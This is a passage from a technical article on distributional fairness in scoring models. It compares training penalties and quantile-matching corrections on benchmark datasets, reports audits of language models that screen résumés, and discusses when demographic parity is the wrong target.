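|---|---|---|---|---|---|
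| Drug | 1,885 | 6.7 | 416 | 0.823 | 0.825 |
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | 8.4 | 217 | 0.829 | 0.829 |
| Compas | 6,172 | 10.0 | 2,299 | 0.661 | 0.666 |
| Adult | 45,222 | 150 | ran out of memory | 0.842 | none |

Energy distance was 26 to 230 times faster than the Sinkhorn method, with almost the same trade-off between accuracy and unfairness. But much of the difference in speed may come from the use of batches rather than the choice of distance. The Sinkhorn method had no public code, so Rychener and colleagues wrote their own version, which used the entire training set at every step. Their energy distance method used batches of 128 or 2,048, which the unbiased estimator makes possible. A version of W1 or W2 based on sorting would probably also have been much faster than Sinkhorn, since the model had only one output.

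The energy distance method could be faster too. Its memory use grows with the square of the batch size because it compares all pairs, but a single score makes this unnecessary. If a group's n scores in increasing order are s₁ to sₙ, the distances between all its pairs add up to

Σ (2i − n − 1) sᵢ,

so a sort replaces the comparison of pairs. For group A's four applicants, the multipliers are −3, −1, 1 and 3, and the total is 0.70. Dividing by the six pairs gives an average distance of 0.117. The sum over pairs from different groups is the total for everyone minus the totals for the two groups.

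Training on the Adult data took 30 seconds instead of 150 when the penalty covered only people with a positive true outcome. This may be because there were fewer pairs to compare.

Simpler penalties can be faster still. With a linear model, the covariance constraint of Zafar and colleagues took 0.35 seconds on the Drug data and 29 seconds on Adult, while the energy distance penalty took 5.9 and 160 seconds. The covariance constraint was slower only on Communities and Crime, which has 99 attributes, where it took 81 seconds and the energy distance penalty took 5.9. However, the covariance constraint controls only a form of the mean gap.

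Batch training also has a fixed overhead that outweighs its speed advantage on small datasets. In a regression on 395 students' maths grades, the energy distance method took 4.1 seconds, while two convex fairness methods took 0.2 and 1.5 seconds. On the larger Communities and Crime dataset, energy distance took 11 seconds and the convex methods took 168 and 710 seconds.

### Correcting scores after training

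A developer can avoid a training penalty by fitting an ordinary model and then adjusting its scores. In *Achieving Downstream Fairness with Geometric Repair*, Kwegyir-Aggrey, Dai and colleagues (2022) describe a company that supplies several hospitals with one model of the risk of severe illness. Outreach teams use thresholds between 0.3 and 0.5 to decide whom to contact, and clinical teams use thresholds between 0.55 and 0.9 to decide whom to treat. Because the thresholds vary, the company cannot correct the model for just one, but it can give all groups the same distribution of scores.

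The correction finds the fraction u of a person's own group that scores no higher than they do, then replaces their score with the value at fraction u of a common distribution. This common distribution is usually a barycentre, the distribution with the smallest average distance to the groups' own distributions, weighted by group size. If the distance is the squared W2, each quantile of the barycentre is the weighted average of the groups' quantiles. For the eight applicants, whose groups are the same size, this is the midpoint:

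| Rank within group | Score in group A | Score in group B | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.325 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.675 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

At a threshold of 0.7, the bank now approves the top applicant from each group, instead of two from group B. Applicants keep their order within their group, and the gap is zero at every threshold.

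To apply the method, the developer sorts and stores each group's scores once, then corrects a new person's score with a quick search of the sorted list. This requires no retraining and no access to the model's internals. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues point out that the method also works on data without known outcomes.

The choice of barycentre depends on what the developer wants to preserve. Jiang and colleagues proved that moving all groups to the W1 barycentre changes the fewest decisions on average, if the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With two groups of unequal size, the W1 barycentre is the larger group's distribution, since moving fewer people changes fewer decisions. If group A had three times as many members as group B, and each group's score distribution stayed the same as before, moving only group B would change 6.9% of decisions on average, compared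 with 10.3% for moving both groups to the weighted average of their quantiles.

The weighted average is better for accuracy. *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under its assumptions, the weighted average gives the smallest expected squared error of any prediction that satisfies distributional parity. The same is true for cross-entropy, the usual measure of error for predicted probabilities. For other measures, such as absolute error, the best common distribution generally has no simple formula.

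Feng and colleagues therefore estimate it from the data. They first fit a separate model for each group with any standard method, and convert each prediction to a rank between 0 and 1 within its group. They then pool the groups and fit one non-decreasing function that predicts the outcome from the rank. Because everyone with the same rank gets the same prediction, any such function satisfies distributional parity. The fitting problem no longer needs the fairness constraint, which had made it non-convex.

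Isotonic regression is one way to fit the function. It starts with people's outcomes in order of rank. Wherever the outcomes fall from one rank to the next, the algorithm merges the neighbours and gives them a single best value, which for squared error is their average. It repeats this until no decreases remain. The algorithm fits one function to the data from all groups, so a small group does not need a reliable function of its own, though it still needs a reliable model and ranking.

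The method assumes that the outcome depends on a person's features and group only through one underlying quantity, such as a probability or an expected count. Feng and colleagues proved that the corrected predictions converge to the best fair predictions as the sample grows. If the best common quantile function has two bounded derivatives, the guaranteed error shrinks no faster than n^(−5/14), so halving it takes about seven times as much data. The proof also assumes that the two steps use separate data, but the experiments used the same data for both to avoid wasting any. In tests on US crime data, with communities grouped by predominant race, the method had lower prediction error than an earlier fair quantile regression method and kept KS low.

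Quantile matching achieves exact parity only for the people whose scores define the quantiles. If a developer estimates the quantiles from 200 people in one group and 10,000 in the other, KS between the groups' corrected scores will average about 0.06 among new people, the same as the noise floor for those sample sizes. Ties can also prevent a match. If everyone in one group is tied at 0.5, no rule based on the score alone can spread them out to match another group, so the correction would have to assign different scores at random.

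A developer who finds the full correction too disruptive can move each score only part of the way to its target. Moving every score halfway cuts W1 in half, but it may not reduce KS. If everyone in group A scores 0.49 and everyone in group B scores 0.51, moving them halfway gives scores of 0.495 and 0.505, and a threshold of 0.5 still separates the groups completely.

The main practical limit is that the correction requires each person's group membership when the model is in use. In the example above, a score of 0.60 in group A and 0.90 in group B both become 0.75, so the bank cannot correct a score without knowing the applicant's group. That information may be missing at deployment, and Huang and colleagues note that laws against disparate treatment prohibit the explicit use of sensitive attributes. Both they and Jiang and colleagues offer versions that use group membership only during training,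 but these have the same drawbacks as training with a penalty.

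## Checking models corrected for the mean or one threshold

Experiments since 2019 show that correcting a model only for group means, or only for selection rates at one threshold, often leaves large gaps elsewhere in the score distributions and sometimes widens the overall gap.

### Correcting selection rates at 0.5

Jiang and colleagues tested several corrections on four public datasets. In the Adult income data, the groups are Black women, Black men, White women and White men. The Bank Marketing data has 41,188 records. There, the model predicts whether a customer will subscribe to a term deposit, and the groups are five age bands.

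One correction started from an ordinary logistic regression and added a constant to every score in a group. It used a different constant for each group, with the aim of equalising selection rates at 0.5. Jiang and colleagues then measured two gaps on test data:

- The gap at 0.5 compares each group's selection rate with that of the whole population and adds up the differences.
- The average gap compares each pair of groups at 100 thresholds between 0 and 1, averages over the thresholds and adds up the results for all pairs. It can exceed 1, because Adult has six pairs of groups and Bank Marketing has ten.

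| Dataset and model | Gap at 0.5 | Average gap, summed over pairs | Error at 0.5 | Error averaged over thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, uncorrected | 0.413 | 0.806 | 14.2% | 19.8% |
| Adult, shifted to match at 0.5 | 0.327 | 1.058 | 16.5% | 28.9% |
| Adult, Wasserstein penalty | 0.014 | 0.044 | 19.9% | 20.8% |
| Adult, quantile matching | 0.013 | 0.042 | 17.4% | 21.4% |
| Bank, uncorrected | 0.135 | 0.610 | 9.4% | 13.8% |
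| Bank, shifted to match at 0.5 | 0.018 | 1.057 | 9.7% | 18.1% |
| Bank, Wasserstein penalty | 0.001 | 0.050 | 11.4% | 15.1% |
| Bank, quantile matching | 0.016 | 0.062 | 10.0% | 14.4% |

On Bank Marketing, the shift nearly closed the gap at 0.5 but raised the average gap from 0.61 to 1.057, or from about 0.06 to 0.11 per pair of groups. On Adult, it removed only a fifth of the gap at 0.5, and the average gap still rose. When Jiang and colleagues averaged the first measure over all thresholds, it also rose, from 0.134 to 0.367 on Bank Marketing and from 0.426 to 0.551 on Adult. The different ways of comparing groups therefore do not explain why the average gap rose while the gap at 0.5 fell.

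Shifting one group's scores can close the gap at a threshold but increase W1. Suppose the scores are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6 in group A, and 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 in group B. At a threshold of 0.5, one person in group A qualifies and nobody in group B does. Adding 0.1 to every score in group B raises its top score to 0.5, which closes that gap. But it also raises the three low scores, which already matched group A's, so W1 doubles from 0.05 to 0.1.

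A shift works better when one group's scores are lower than another's by about the same amount across the whole scale. This may be why it reduced the average gap on the other two datasets, from 0.103 to 0.045 on German Credit and from 7.649 to 2.679 on Communities and Crime, which has 28 pairs of groups.

Targeting one threshold does not always increase the gap elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues also trained a linear model that constrained selection rates at a single threshold. On Bank Marketing, this reduced the average gap from 0.61 to 0.076, with an error of 10.5% at a threshold of 0.5. A version with constraints at 21 thresholds did worse on Bank Marketing (an average gap of 0.184) and Adult, but better on the other two datasets.

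The Wasserstein penalty, which targets the whole distribution, cut the average gap by more than 90% on both Adult and Bank Marketing. It also raised the error at a threshold of 0.5 by 5.7 percentage points on Adult and 2.0 points on Bank Marketing. Jiang and colleagues chose the penalty settings that gave the smallest average gap, so these increases in error are not the smallest possible.

Some of the penalised models may barely distinguish between people at a threshold of 0.5. On Communities and Crime, a community counts as high-crime if its crime rate is above the 70th percentile, so a model that never predicted high crime would be wrong about 30% of the time. The penalised model had no gap at 0.5 and an error of 31.3%, compared with 11.6% for the uncorrected model. A second penalised version, which did not use group membership as an input, had the same error. We would expect both results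 if the models gave every community the same prediction, because selection rates would then be equal across groups.

Quantile matching was a better compromise on Adult and Bank Marketing. On Bank Marketing, it removed about 90% of the average gap and raised the error at a threshold of 0.5 by only 0.6 points.

### Correcting the mean

Han and colleagues trained neural networks on ten random splits of each dataset and re-evaluated two common corrections with measures of the whole distribution. One correction penalized the mean gap. The other, adversarial training, trained a second network to predict each person's group from the classifier's output, and trained the classifier to make those predictions fail.

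The table gives two of their results, in percent. The area between densities is twice TV, so it can reach 200%. ACS-Income is a newer and larger set of US census records than Adult, with the same prediction task.

| Groups and model | Accuracy | Mean gap | Gap at 0.5 | W1 | Area between densities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult by race, uncorrected | 85.5 | 20.0 | 19.3 | 20.0 | 64.7 |
| Adult by race, mean penalty | 85.3 | 0.8 | 14.2 | 10.8 | 62.2 |
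| Adult by race, adversarial | 80.0 | 1.6 | 3.9 | 2.6 | 21.3 |
| ACS-Income by gender, uncorrected | 81.8 | 8.0 | 9.1 | 8.0 | 14.7 |
| ACS-Income by gender, mean penalty | 80.9 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| ACS-Income by gender, adversarial | 78.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

On Adult by race, the penalty removed 96% of the mean gap but less than half of W1, and it hardly changed the area between the densities. Before the correction, W1 equalled the mean gap, so one group had the higher selection rate at every threshold. Afterwards, W1 was ten points larger than the mean gap, which is possible only if the cumulative curves cross. The area where one group had the higher selection rate was about 5.8 points and the area where the other did was about 5.0, so the two mostly cancelled out in the mean gap.

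For employment predictions, with men and women as the groups, the mean penalty left a mean gap of 0.4 points and a gap of 1.0 point at the 0.5 threshold. W1 was still 3.3 points, down from 7.1 before the correction. An auditor who looked only at the first two figures might well have approved the model without noticing the remaining difference between the score distributions.

On ACS-Income by gender, the same penalty also closed most of the gap between the score distributions, reducing W1 from 8.0 to 1.6 points. W1 still equalled the mean gap, so the gaps that remained at individual thresholds all favoured the same group. The uncorrected distributions were much more alike than those on Adult, which may have made the mean a better guide to the whole distribution.

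Adversarial training gave a lower W1 than the mean penalty on all four tabular datasets, but it was less accurate. It lost 5.5 points on Adult by race, 3.4 on ACS-Income by gender, and 9.2 on Adult by gender, where accuracy fell to 76.3%. About 75% of people in the Adult data earn $50,000 or less, so a model that predicted this for everyone would be almost as accurate.

The other figures for Adult by gender also suggest that the adversarial model gave nearly everyone the same score. W1 was only 0.6 points, but the area between the densities averaged 87.9% and varied widely between runs. If each group's scores form a narrow spike, the spikes can overlap in one run and not in the next, even though the scores are always close together.

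Han and colleagues conclude that researchers have underestimated the conflict between fairness and accuracy. Their results support this for the two methods they tested, but other methods may lose less accuracy. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, quantile matching removed about 95% of the average gap between four groups in the Adult dataset and lowered accuracy by 3.2 points.

### Later benchmark comparisons

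Kim and colleagues compared corrected models that all had the same overall mean gap. On a Dutch dataset, they set this gap between men and women to 0.12, then measured it separately among married and unmarried people.

Among married people, the model with a mean penalty had a mean gap of 0.164 and a W1 of 0.172, but its gap in selection rates was 0.372. The cumulative curves barely crossed, and the gap between them was much wider at the decision threshold than elsewhere. Among unmarried people, the same model's selection-rate gap was 0.131.

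Their own method matches men and women with similar features and penalises differences between the matched people's scores. Among married people, it had the smallest gap of the four methods on all three measures, with a selection-rate gap of 0.204. Its overall trade-off between accuracy and W1 was competitive with those of the other methods on most datasets.

Liu and colleagues compared their Cauchy-Schwarz penalty with penalties on the mean gap, MMD, mutual information and a related kernel measure. They grouped people in two ways in each of five datasets, which gave ten comparisons. The Cauchy-Schwarz penalty gave the smallest demographic parity gap in five of them, mutual information in four and the mean penalty in one. The Cauchy-Schwarz penalty also gave the smallest equal opportunity gap in nine of the ten.

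Their results for men and women in the Adult data show why one parity figure is not enough:

| Penalty | Accuracy | Parity gap, points | Equal opportunity gap, points | Ratio of selection rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 16.5 | 8.4 | not given |
| Mean gap | 82.4% | 1.3 | 20.2 | 81% |
| Cauchy-Schwarz | 83.3% | 2.4 | 2.3 | 98% |

The mean penalty gave a smaller parity gap than Cauchy-Schwarz but a less equal ratio of selection rates. If the parity gap were a difference in selection rates, a gap of 1.3 points and a ratio of 81% would mean the model selected about 7% of one group and 5.5% of the other. That would be surprisingly few, since about 25% of people in the data earn more than $50,000. The gap is therefore more likely to be a difference in mean scores, which the mean penalty targets directly.

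Liu and colleagues present density plots of the whole distributions. The curves overlap more with their penalty than with the others, but the plots alone do not show how much W1 or KS changed.

### Language models that score résumés

Some employers screen applicants with large language models, which can give a score, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking. A model that looks fair on one of these outputs may not be fair on another. Three audits from 2026 tested models on applications that had the same qualifications but different signals of group membership.

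Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, used a language model to write one résumé for each of 100 job descriptions in Singapore. They made 40 variants of each résumé by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with men or women from four ethnic groups. Eighteen language models then judged the résumés in two ways:

- Each model scored every résumé from 1 to 100. The researchers recorded each group's top-score rate, which shows how often its résumés received the highest score for the job. This is a selection rate with the threshold set at the highest score.
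- Each model compared every variant with a version that had none of the added details. The researchers recorded how often each group's variants won.

Scoring candidates and comparing them directly gave similar gaps between the best- and worst-treated groups, averaging 6.3 percentage points for top-score rates and 6.5 for win rates. Both methods ranked Chinese men first and the Chinese and Caucasian groups above the Malay and Indian groups. But Malay women did worst on scores, while Indian candidates did worst in direct comparisons. Men ranked above women in all four ethnic groups on scores, but Malay and Indian women ranked above men from the same group in direct comparisons.

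The models responded to the added details even when gaps between groups were small. If they had ignored the details, all versions of a résumé would have tied for the top score and every group's top-score rate would have been 100%, but the average was about 30%. Some of the details, such as membership of a robotics club, could reasonably count as relevant to a job. However, when Tan and colleagues changed only the languages listed, the Chinese-associated version still had the highest win rate in all four models they tested.

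The wording of the prompt also affected the gaps of individual models. The original prompt told models to use the full range of scores. When the researchers instead told them to give identical candidates identical scores, the average gap in top-score rates across four smaller models fell only from 6.7 to 6.1 points, and the gap for one of them, Qwen3-8B, rose from 3.6 to 6.8.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether changing the type of output could reverse the direction of a model's bias. Lukk had reported such a reversal in decisions about charitable aid, where models favoured minority applicants in ratings but penalised some of them in rankings. Vohra and Ravikiran gave five models applications for jobs, loans and emergency care that differed only in the applicant's name. The models rated each application from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked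 applicants in sets of four.

The audit did not find the reversal. None of its 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, Black applicants were rated 0.047 points higher than White applicants, shortlisted at a rate 0.2 percentage points lower, and ranked 0.03 positions higher. For rankings of loan applicants and patients, the audit was not precise enough to rule out a penalty as large as the one Lukk had found.

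The audit's design also affected the rankings, as being listed first improved rank by 0.11 positions. In standardised terms, this was about twice the largest demographic effect, although the difference between the two was within the margin of error.

The models always ranked four applications equal when they differed only in the names, or only in a hobby or neighbourhood. They usually identified both kinds of request as tests of fairness or bias. These ties do not show how a model would rank real applicants, whose qualifications differ. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore based their ranking results on sets of applications of varying quality, with each race appearing equally often at each quality level.

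An unbalanced sample can also create a false result. In one robustness check, the Black names in the sample had appeared on weaker applications, and new wording seemed to lower Black applicants' ratings by 0.32 points relative to White applicants'. The effect shrank to 0.01 points when the researchers compared the same applications.

Results can also change from one model to the next. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked each of 14 models for yes-or-no decisions on about 24,000 pairs of job applications. The applications in a pair differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or White Americans. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, approved applications with White names 2.12 percentage points more often. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured applications with Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant difference.

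Yes-or-no decisions show the gap at only one threshold, so the results of Gao and colleagues do not show what would happen if an employer asked the same models for scores and interviewed only the top few applicants.

### A routine for checking a corrected model

A developer can check a correction using the scores and groups of people outside the training data. The steps below use the earlier four-person groups, after the shift that gave group B scores of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5.

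1. Check that the model still distinguishes between people. Compare its accuracy with that of a model that gives everyone the same decision, and look at the spread of its scores. A gap near zero means little if nearly everyone has the same score.
2. Plot both groups' cumulative curves before and after the correction, and mark the threshold in use.
3. Look for places where the curves cross. In the example, group B has the higher selection rate at thresholds just above 0.1, and group A has it just above 0.5. The figures give the same warning, because W1 is 0.1 and the mean gap is only 0.05. Before the shift, both were 0.05.
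4. Recompute the gap at nearby thresholds, such as 0.05 and 0.1 on either side. In the example, the gap is zero at 0.5 but 25 percentage points at 0.55. If scores are tightly bunched, also try thresholds that would select slightly more or fewer people, because a tiny change in the threshold could affect many of them.
5. Compare W1 and KS with their values before the correction and with the noise floor. If either has risen by more than sampling noise can explain, the correction has made the model less fair at other thresholds.
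6. Repeat the check within large subgroups, such as married and unmarried people, and again whenever the model changes. For a language model, also repeat it after a change to the prompt or the type of output, and vary the order of candidates in any ranking.

If a large gap appears close to the threshold in use, the developer should correct the whole score distribution, or at least the part that covers the thresholds users might choose. If the gap appears only at thresholds that nobody will use, the existing correction may be enough, as long as the threshold stays fixed and nobody uses the scores for another purpose.

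## When equal distributions are the wrong target

Enforcing distributional parity can remove group score differences that affect nobody, or that reflect accurate information about people. Parity also permits some kinds of unfair treatment, because it does not limit which members of a group get the high scores.

### One threshold or many

Suppose a bank will lend only at a threshold of 0.5. Among the eight loan applicants, half of each group already qualifies, so the differences at other thresholds don't affect any decision. Removing those differences would make the scores less accurate.

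Hu, Ratz and Charpentier (2023), in *Parametric Fairness with Statistical Guarantees*, give a formula for the smallest possible loss. If the original scores are the best available predictions, distributional parity between two groups raises the expected squared error by at least

π(1 − π) · W2²,

where π is one group's share of the population. If the eight applicants' scores are their true chances of repayment, the error rises from 0.184 to 0.203. The equivalent price of mean parity is π(1 − π) times the squared mean gap, which is zero here.

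For linear models with normally distributed features, Tierny and colleagues show that once the groups' averages match, any remaining gap comes from differences in the spread of their predictions. Distributional parity requires the further sacrifice of removing those differences.

Less accurate scores need not make the bank's decisions worse. Among rules with equal selection rates, the most accurate approves the same top fraction of each group. Quantile matching keeps people in order within their group, so the bank can follow that rule by choosing a suitable threshold for the corrected scores. If the bank knows each applicant's group, the stricter correction therefore makes its decisions no less accurate than equalising selection rates alone. The loss of accuracy in the scores does matter if the bank also uses them as probabilities, for example to set interest rates. Training penalties can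 reduce accuracy more, and some penalised models in earlier experiments lost several points.

The main argument for the stricter version is that thresholds move and people reuse scores. Whether this matters depends on a few facts:

- who can change the threshold, and whether they must repeat the audit first
- whether other lenders or departments receive the scores
- whether the score also sets a price, a loan amount or a place in a queue

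A bank can reasonably aim for threshold parity alone if it uses a fixed threshold and doesn't share its scores. Most legal rules on selection rates also test for threshold parity. It isn't enough for a company that sells scores to many lenders, because those lenders may use different thresholds.

### Senior candidates and missing information

Score distributions can differ because a model has better information about one group. Rychener and colleagues give an example in which an employer sets job candidates' salaries by predicting their skill on a scale from 0 to 1. The model's inputs are each candidate's college grades and whether they are over 40. Junior candidates' skill equals their grades, while senior candidates' skill equals their work experience, which the employer has not recorded. Grades and experience are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both age groups.

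The most accurate model gives each junior candidate a score equal to their grade and each senior candidate a score of 0.5. Both groups average 0.5, so mean parity holds, but the distributions are far apart, with a W1 of 0.25 and a KS of 0.5.

Under exact distributional parity, the most accurate prediction for a candidate with grade x becomes

½ + p₁(x − ½),

where p₁ is the share of junior candidates. Senior candidates' predictions now depend on their grades, which have nothing to do with their skill. Rychener and colleagues compare a high salary for a senior candidate to winning a lottery. They consider it fairer to give all senior candidates the same prediction.

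The correction also makes the predictions for junior candidates less accurate, by pulling them towards 0.5. Overall, the expected squared error rises from p₀/12 to p₀(1 + p₁)/12, where p₀ and p₁ are the shares of senior and junior candidates. With equal numbers in each group, the error rises from 0.042 to 0.063. The paper prints a different formula for the second error, which gives about 0.36. That figure cannot be right, because predicting 0.5 for everyone would also satisfy parity, with an error of only 0.083.

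The lottery looks less absurd if the employer uses the predictions to hire. At a threshold of 0.6, the most accurate model selects 40% of junior candidates and no senior ones, although 40% of senior candidates are skilled enough. If the groups are the same size, the corrected model selects 30% of each. This gives senior candidates a chance of being hired, but the model still doesn't identify the skilled ones. Recording work experience would allow the model to predict everyone's skill exactly, and the two distributions would then match without correction.

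### Biased labels

The argument from accuracy assumes the recorded outcomes are correct. In another example from Rychener and colleagues, the outcomes used for training understate one group's success. Each group is half the population, and half of each group has a feature that makes success more likely.

| Group | Has the feature | True chance of success | Recorded chance | Selected without parity | Selected with parity |
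|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | 0.3 | 0.4 | no | no |
| A | yes | 0.7 | 0.4 | no | yes |
| B | no | 0.3 | 0.3 | no | no |
| B | yes | 0.7 | 0.7 | yes | yes |

Without a parity constraint, the classifier with the fewest recorded errors selects half of group B and nobody in group A. With the constraint, it selects everyone with the feature. Its error rate against the recorded outcomes rises from 0.35 to 0.40, but its error rate against the true outcomes falls from 0.40 to 0.30. A developer who only had the recorded outcomes would conclude that parity had made the classifier less accurate.

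The improvement depends on how the developer breaks a tie. In group A, the recorded chance is 0.4 with or without the feature, so the developer cannot tell from the records which half to select. Selecting the half without the feature would also satisfy parity and give a recorded error of 0.40, but the true error would be 0.5. Parity corrects the number of people selected from group A, but selecting the right people also requires something like a rule that treats the feature the same way in both groups.

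Rychener and colleagues also prove that if the probability of success given a person's features has the same distribution in both groups, some classifier both satisfies demographic parity and is as accurate as possible. Equal overall success rates do not guarantee this. In a third example, both groups succeed 50% of the time, but the most accurate classifier selects 80% of one group and 20% of the other.

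The case for parity is therefore stronger when there is reason to think that the true outcomes follow this pattern but the recorded ones do not. Evidence for that has to come from outside the data. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) similarly recommends parity when flawed or biased measurement makes the labels untrustworthy, and warns that parity is misleading when the groups' underlying success rates differ.

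### Who gets the same score as whom

Two models can have identical score distributions and score the same people very differently. In the earlier example with equal numbers of homeowners and tenants, homeowners score 0.8 and tenants 0.4 in group A, and the reverse in group B. Distributional parity holds exactly, but the groups' scores differ by 0.4 for both homeowners and tenants.

Kim and colleagues analyse such models by matching people across groups. Exact parity always implies a matching in which the two people in each pair get the same score. Here it pairs homeowners with tenants. Kim and colleagues' theorem also covers approximate parity. If the total variation distance between the groups' score distributions is at most δ, there is a pairing in which the two scores differ by at most 2δ on average.

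Matched demographic parity is the average absolute difference in score between paired people, for a pairing that the developer chooses in advance. In the example, it is 0 if homeowners are paired with tenants and 0.4 if they are paired with other homeowners. It is never below W1 for any pairing, so a model with a small value for a sensible pairing also has a small W1 and a small mean gap.

Kim and colleagues usually choose the pairing that minimises the average squared distance between paired people's features. They prove that the mean gap within any subset of the population is at most the sum of three terms:

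1. the typical distance between paired people, multiplied by how steeply the score can change with the features
2. the TV between the two groups' features within the subset
3. the average score difference between paired people, multiplied by a constant that depends on the subset

Closer pairs reduce the first term. The developer cannot control the second, so the guarantee is weak for a subset in which, say, men and women have very different jobs.

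Kim and colleagues took models with the same overall mean gap and compared their gaps on 1,000 random subsets of each of four datasets. Their method produced the fewest extreme gaps. On the German Credit data, where the overall mean gap between men and women was 0.045, they also measured selection rates separately for younger and older people. Among younger people, the gap was 0.077 with their method, compared with 0.118 and 0.122 for two of its rivals. Among unmarried people in the Dutch data, though, one rival had a slightly smaller gap, 0.061 against 0.068.

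They also changed only each person's group label and measured the share of decisions that stayed the same. Their method had the highest share on three of the four datasets. On Adult, it kept 93.5% of decisions unchanged, compared with 89.9% to 91.5% for the other methods. The mean penalty did slightly better on Bank Marketing.

Matching distributions can also preserve unfairness inside a group. Hu and colleagues warn that a common distribution may reproduce biases related to a second characteristic, such as disability. Suppose half of group A is disabled and scores between 0.2 and 0.3, while the rest score between 0.7 and 0.8. Group B, of the same size, scores between 0.4 and 0.6. Scores are evenly spread within each range. Quantile matching gives half of each group scores between 0.3 and 0.4 and the other half scores between 0.6 and 0.7. Every disabled person in group A stays in the lower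 band, and group B is now split into two bands as well. Hu and colleagues propose using knowledge of the subject to choose the shape of the common distribution, such as a bell curve for university grades.

### Conditional demographic parity

Conditional demographic parity requires equal distributions among people who are alike in some respect that the user considers a legitimate basis for the decision. If L is that feature, score and group must be independent at each value of L:

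P(S ≤ t | G = A, L = l) = P(S ≤ t | G = B, L = l) for every t and l.

The earlier loan example from *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* satisfies ordinary demographic parity for approvals but violates conditional parity at every income level.

| Income | Approval rate, men | Approval rate, women | Share of men | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 60% | 10% | 60% |
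| Medium | 60% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Low | 40% | 20% | 60% | 10% |
| Overall | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

If applicants with similar incomes are equally qualified, the lender appears to discriminate against women. But raising women's approval rates to match men's at each income level would break ordinary parity, because the lender would then approve 70% of women overall and still 50% of men. With these incomes, parity can hold both overall and at each income level only if high earners and low earners have the same approval rate.

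The choice between them depends on whether income is a fair basis for lending. It may be fair if income predicts repayment equally well for men and women. But if one group earns less because employers discriminate, conditioning on income treats the effect of that discrimination as legitimate.

Conditional parity is also harder to achieve and check. A lender could achieve it by using income as the model's only input, but the predictions might be poor. Correcting each income level separately works when there are few levels, but with many, each has too little data. If a level has ten men and ten women, and both groups have a true approval rate of 50%, chance alone produces an average gap of about 18 percentage points in observed rates. *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* instead trains one model on all the data, with a penalty that compares scores only within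 levels. Users still have to choose the legitimate feature and, if it is continuous, divide it into levels.

### Equalized odds

Equalized odds is a fairness criterion that takes outcomes into account. For loans, it requires a bank to select the same share of eventual repayers in each group, and the same share of eventual defaulters. These shares are the true positive rate (TPR) and the false positive rate (FPR). A group's overall repayment rate is its base rate, p. Under equalized odds, the difference between the groups' selection rates is

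(p₀ − p₁)(TPR − FPR).

Both criteria therefore hold together only if the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR, as *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* proves. If TPR equals FPR, the bank selects repayers and defaulters at the same rate, so its decisions are no better than chance.

The paper illustrates the conflict with 6,000 experienced workers, a third of whom repay their mortgages on time, and 2,000 young workers, 10% of whom do.

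| Classifier | TPR, experienced / young | FPR, experienced / young | Selection rate, experienced / young |
|---|---|---|---|
| No better than chance | 30% / 30% | 30% / 30% | 30% / 30% |
| Equalized odds | 70% / 70% | 30% / 30% | 43% / 34% |
| Demographic parity | 70% / 70% | 10% / 26% | 30% / 30% |

The third classifier equalises selection rates by selecting a larger share of young defaulters than of experienced ones. Under equalized odds, a better classifier has a larger gap in selection rates. A perfect classifier would select exactly the people who repay, so its gap would equal the difference in base rates, 23 percentage points.

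The same algebra applies to whole distributions. If repayers' scores have the same distribution in both groups, and so do defaulters' scores, the W1 distance between the groups equals the difference in base rates times the W1 distance between repayers and defaulters. If the base rates differ, such a score can't both separate repayers from defaulters well and satisfy distributional parity.

Measuring equalized odds requires trustworthy outcome data, which demographic parity doesn't need. Records of loan repayment may be reliable enough, but past hiring decisions can contain the discrimination that an auditor wants to find. The paper recommends checking for a difference in base rates before relying on parity.

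Developers can sometimes reduce the conflict without removing it. On the Adult data, when Kim and colleagues paired people by outcome as well as features, the average gap in true and false positive rates fell from 0.027 to 0.020 at the same gap in selection rates. Accuracy rose from 82.6% to 83.0%.

### General objections and replies

*On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) describes two standard objections to group parity, that it is not meritocratic and that it reduces efficiency. If legitimate differences explain unequal outcomes, enforcing parity may discriminate against qualified candidates. The biased-label example answers this objection only when the measure of merit is biased. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (2020) observes that models trained for accuracy rarely satisfy parity by coincidence, so enforcing it requires a moral reason.

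Dwork and colleagues raised a different kind of objection, that parity can hold while individuals receive blatantly unfair treatment. They gave three examples:

- **Reduced utility.** The most talented members of one group study engineering, while the most talented members of the other study finance. An employer that looks for finance graduates in both groups may hire equal shares but miss the best people in the first group.
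- **Self-fulfilling prophecy.** An employer deliberately selects unqualified members of a group, then uses their poor results to justify future discrimination. In a milder form, a firm interviews enough minority candidates to pass an audit but takes little care to invite the best ones.
- **Subset targeting.** An advertiser shows an advertisement to equal shares of both groups, but chooses people in one group who are likely to want the product and people in the other who are not.

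Distributional parity does not prevent any of these, because an employer could match the score distributions across groups and still give the high scores to the wrong people in each group. One reply is to preserve people's order within their group, as quantile matching does. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) argues that this prevents arbitrary adjustments, since students with the same rank within their gender group get consistent predictions. But preserving the order works only if the original ranking is sound. The senior candidates had no ranking to preserve, and in the first example the employer's ranking was already wrong.

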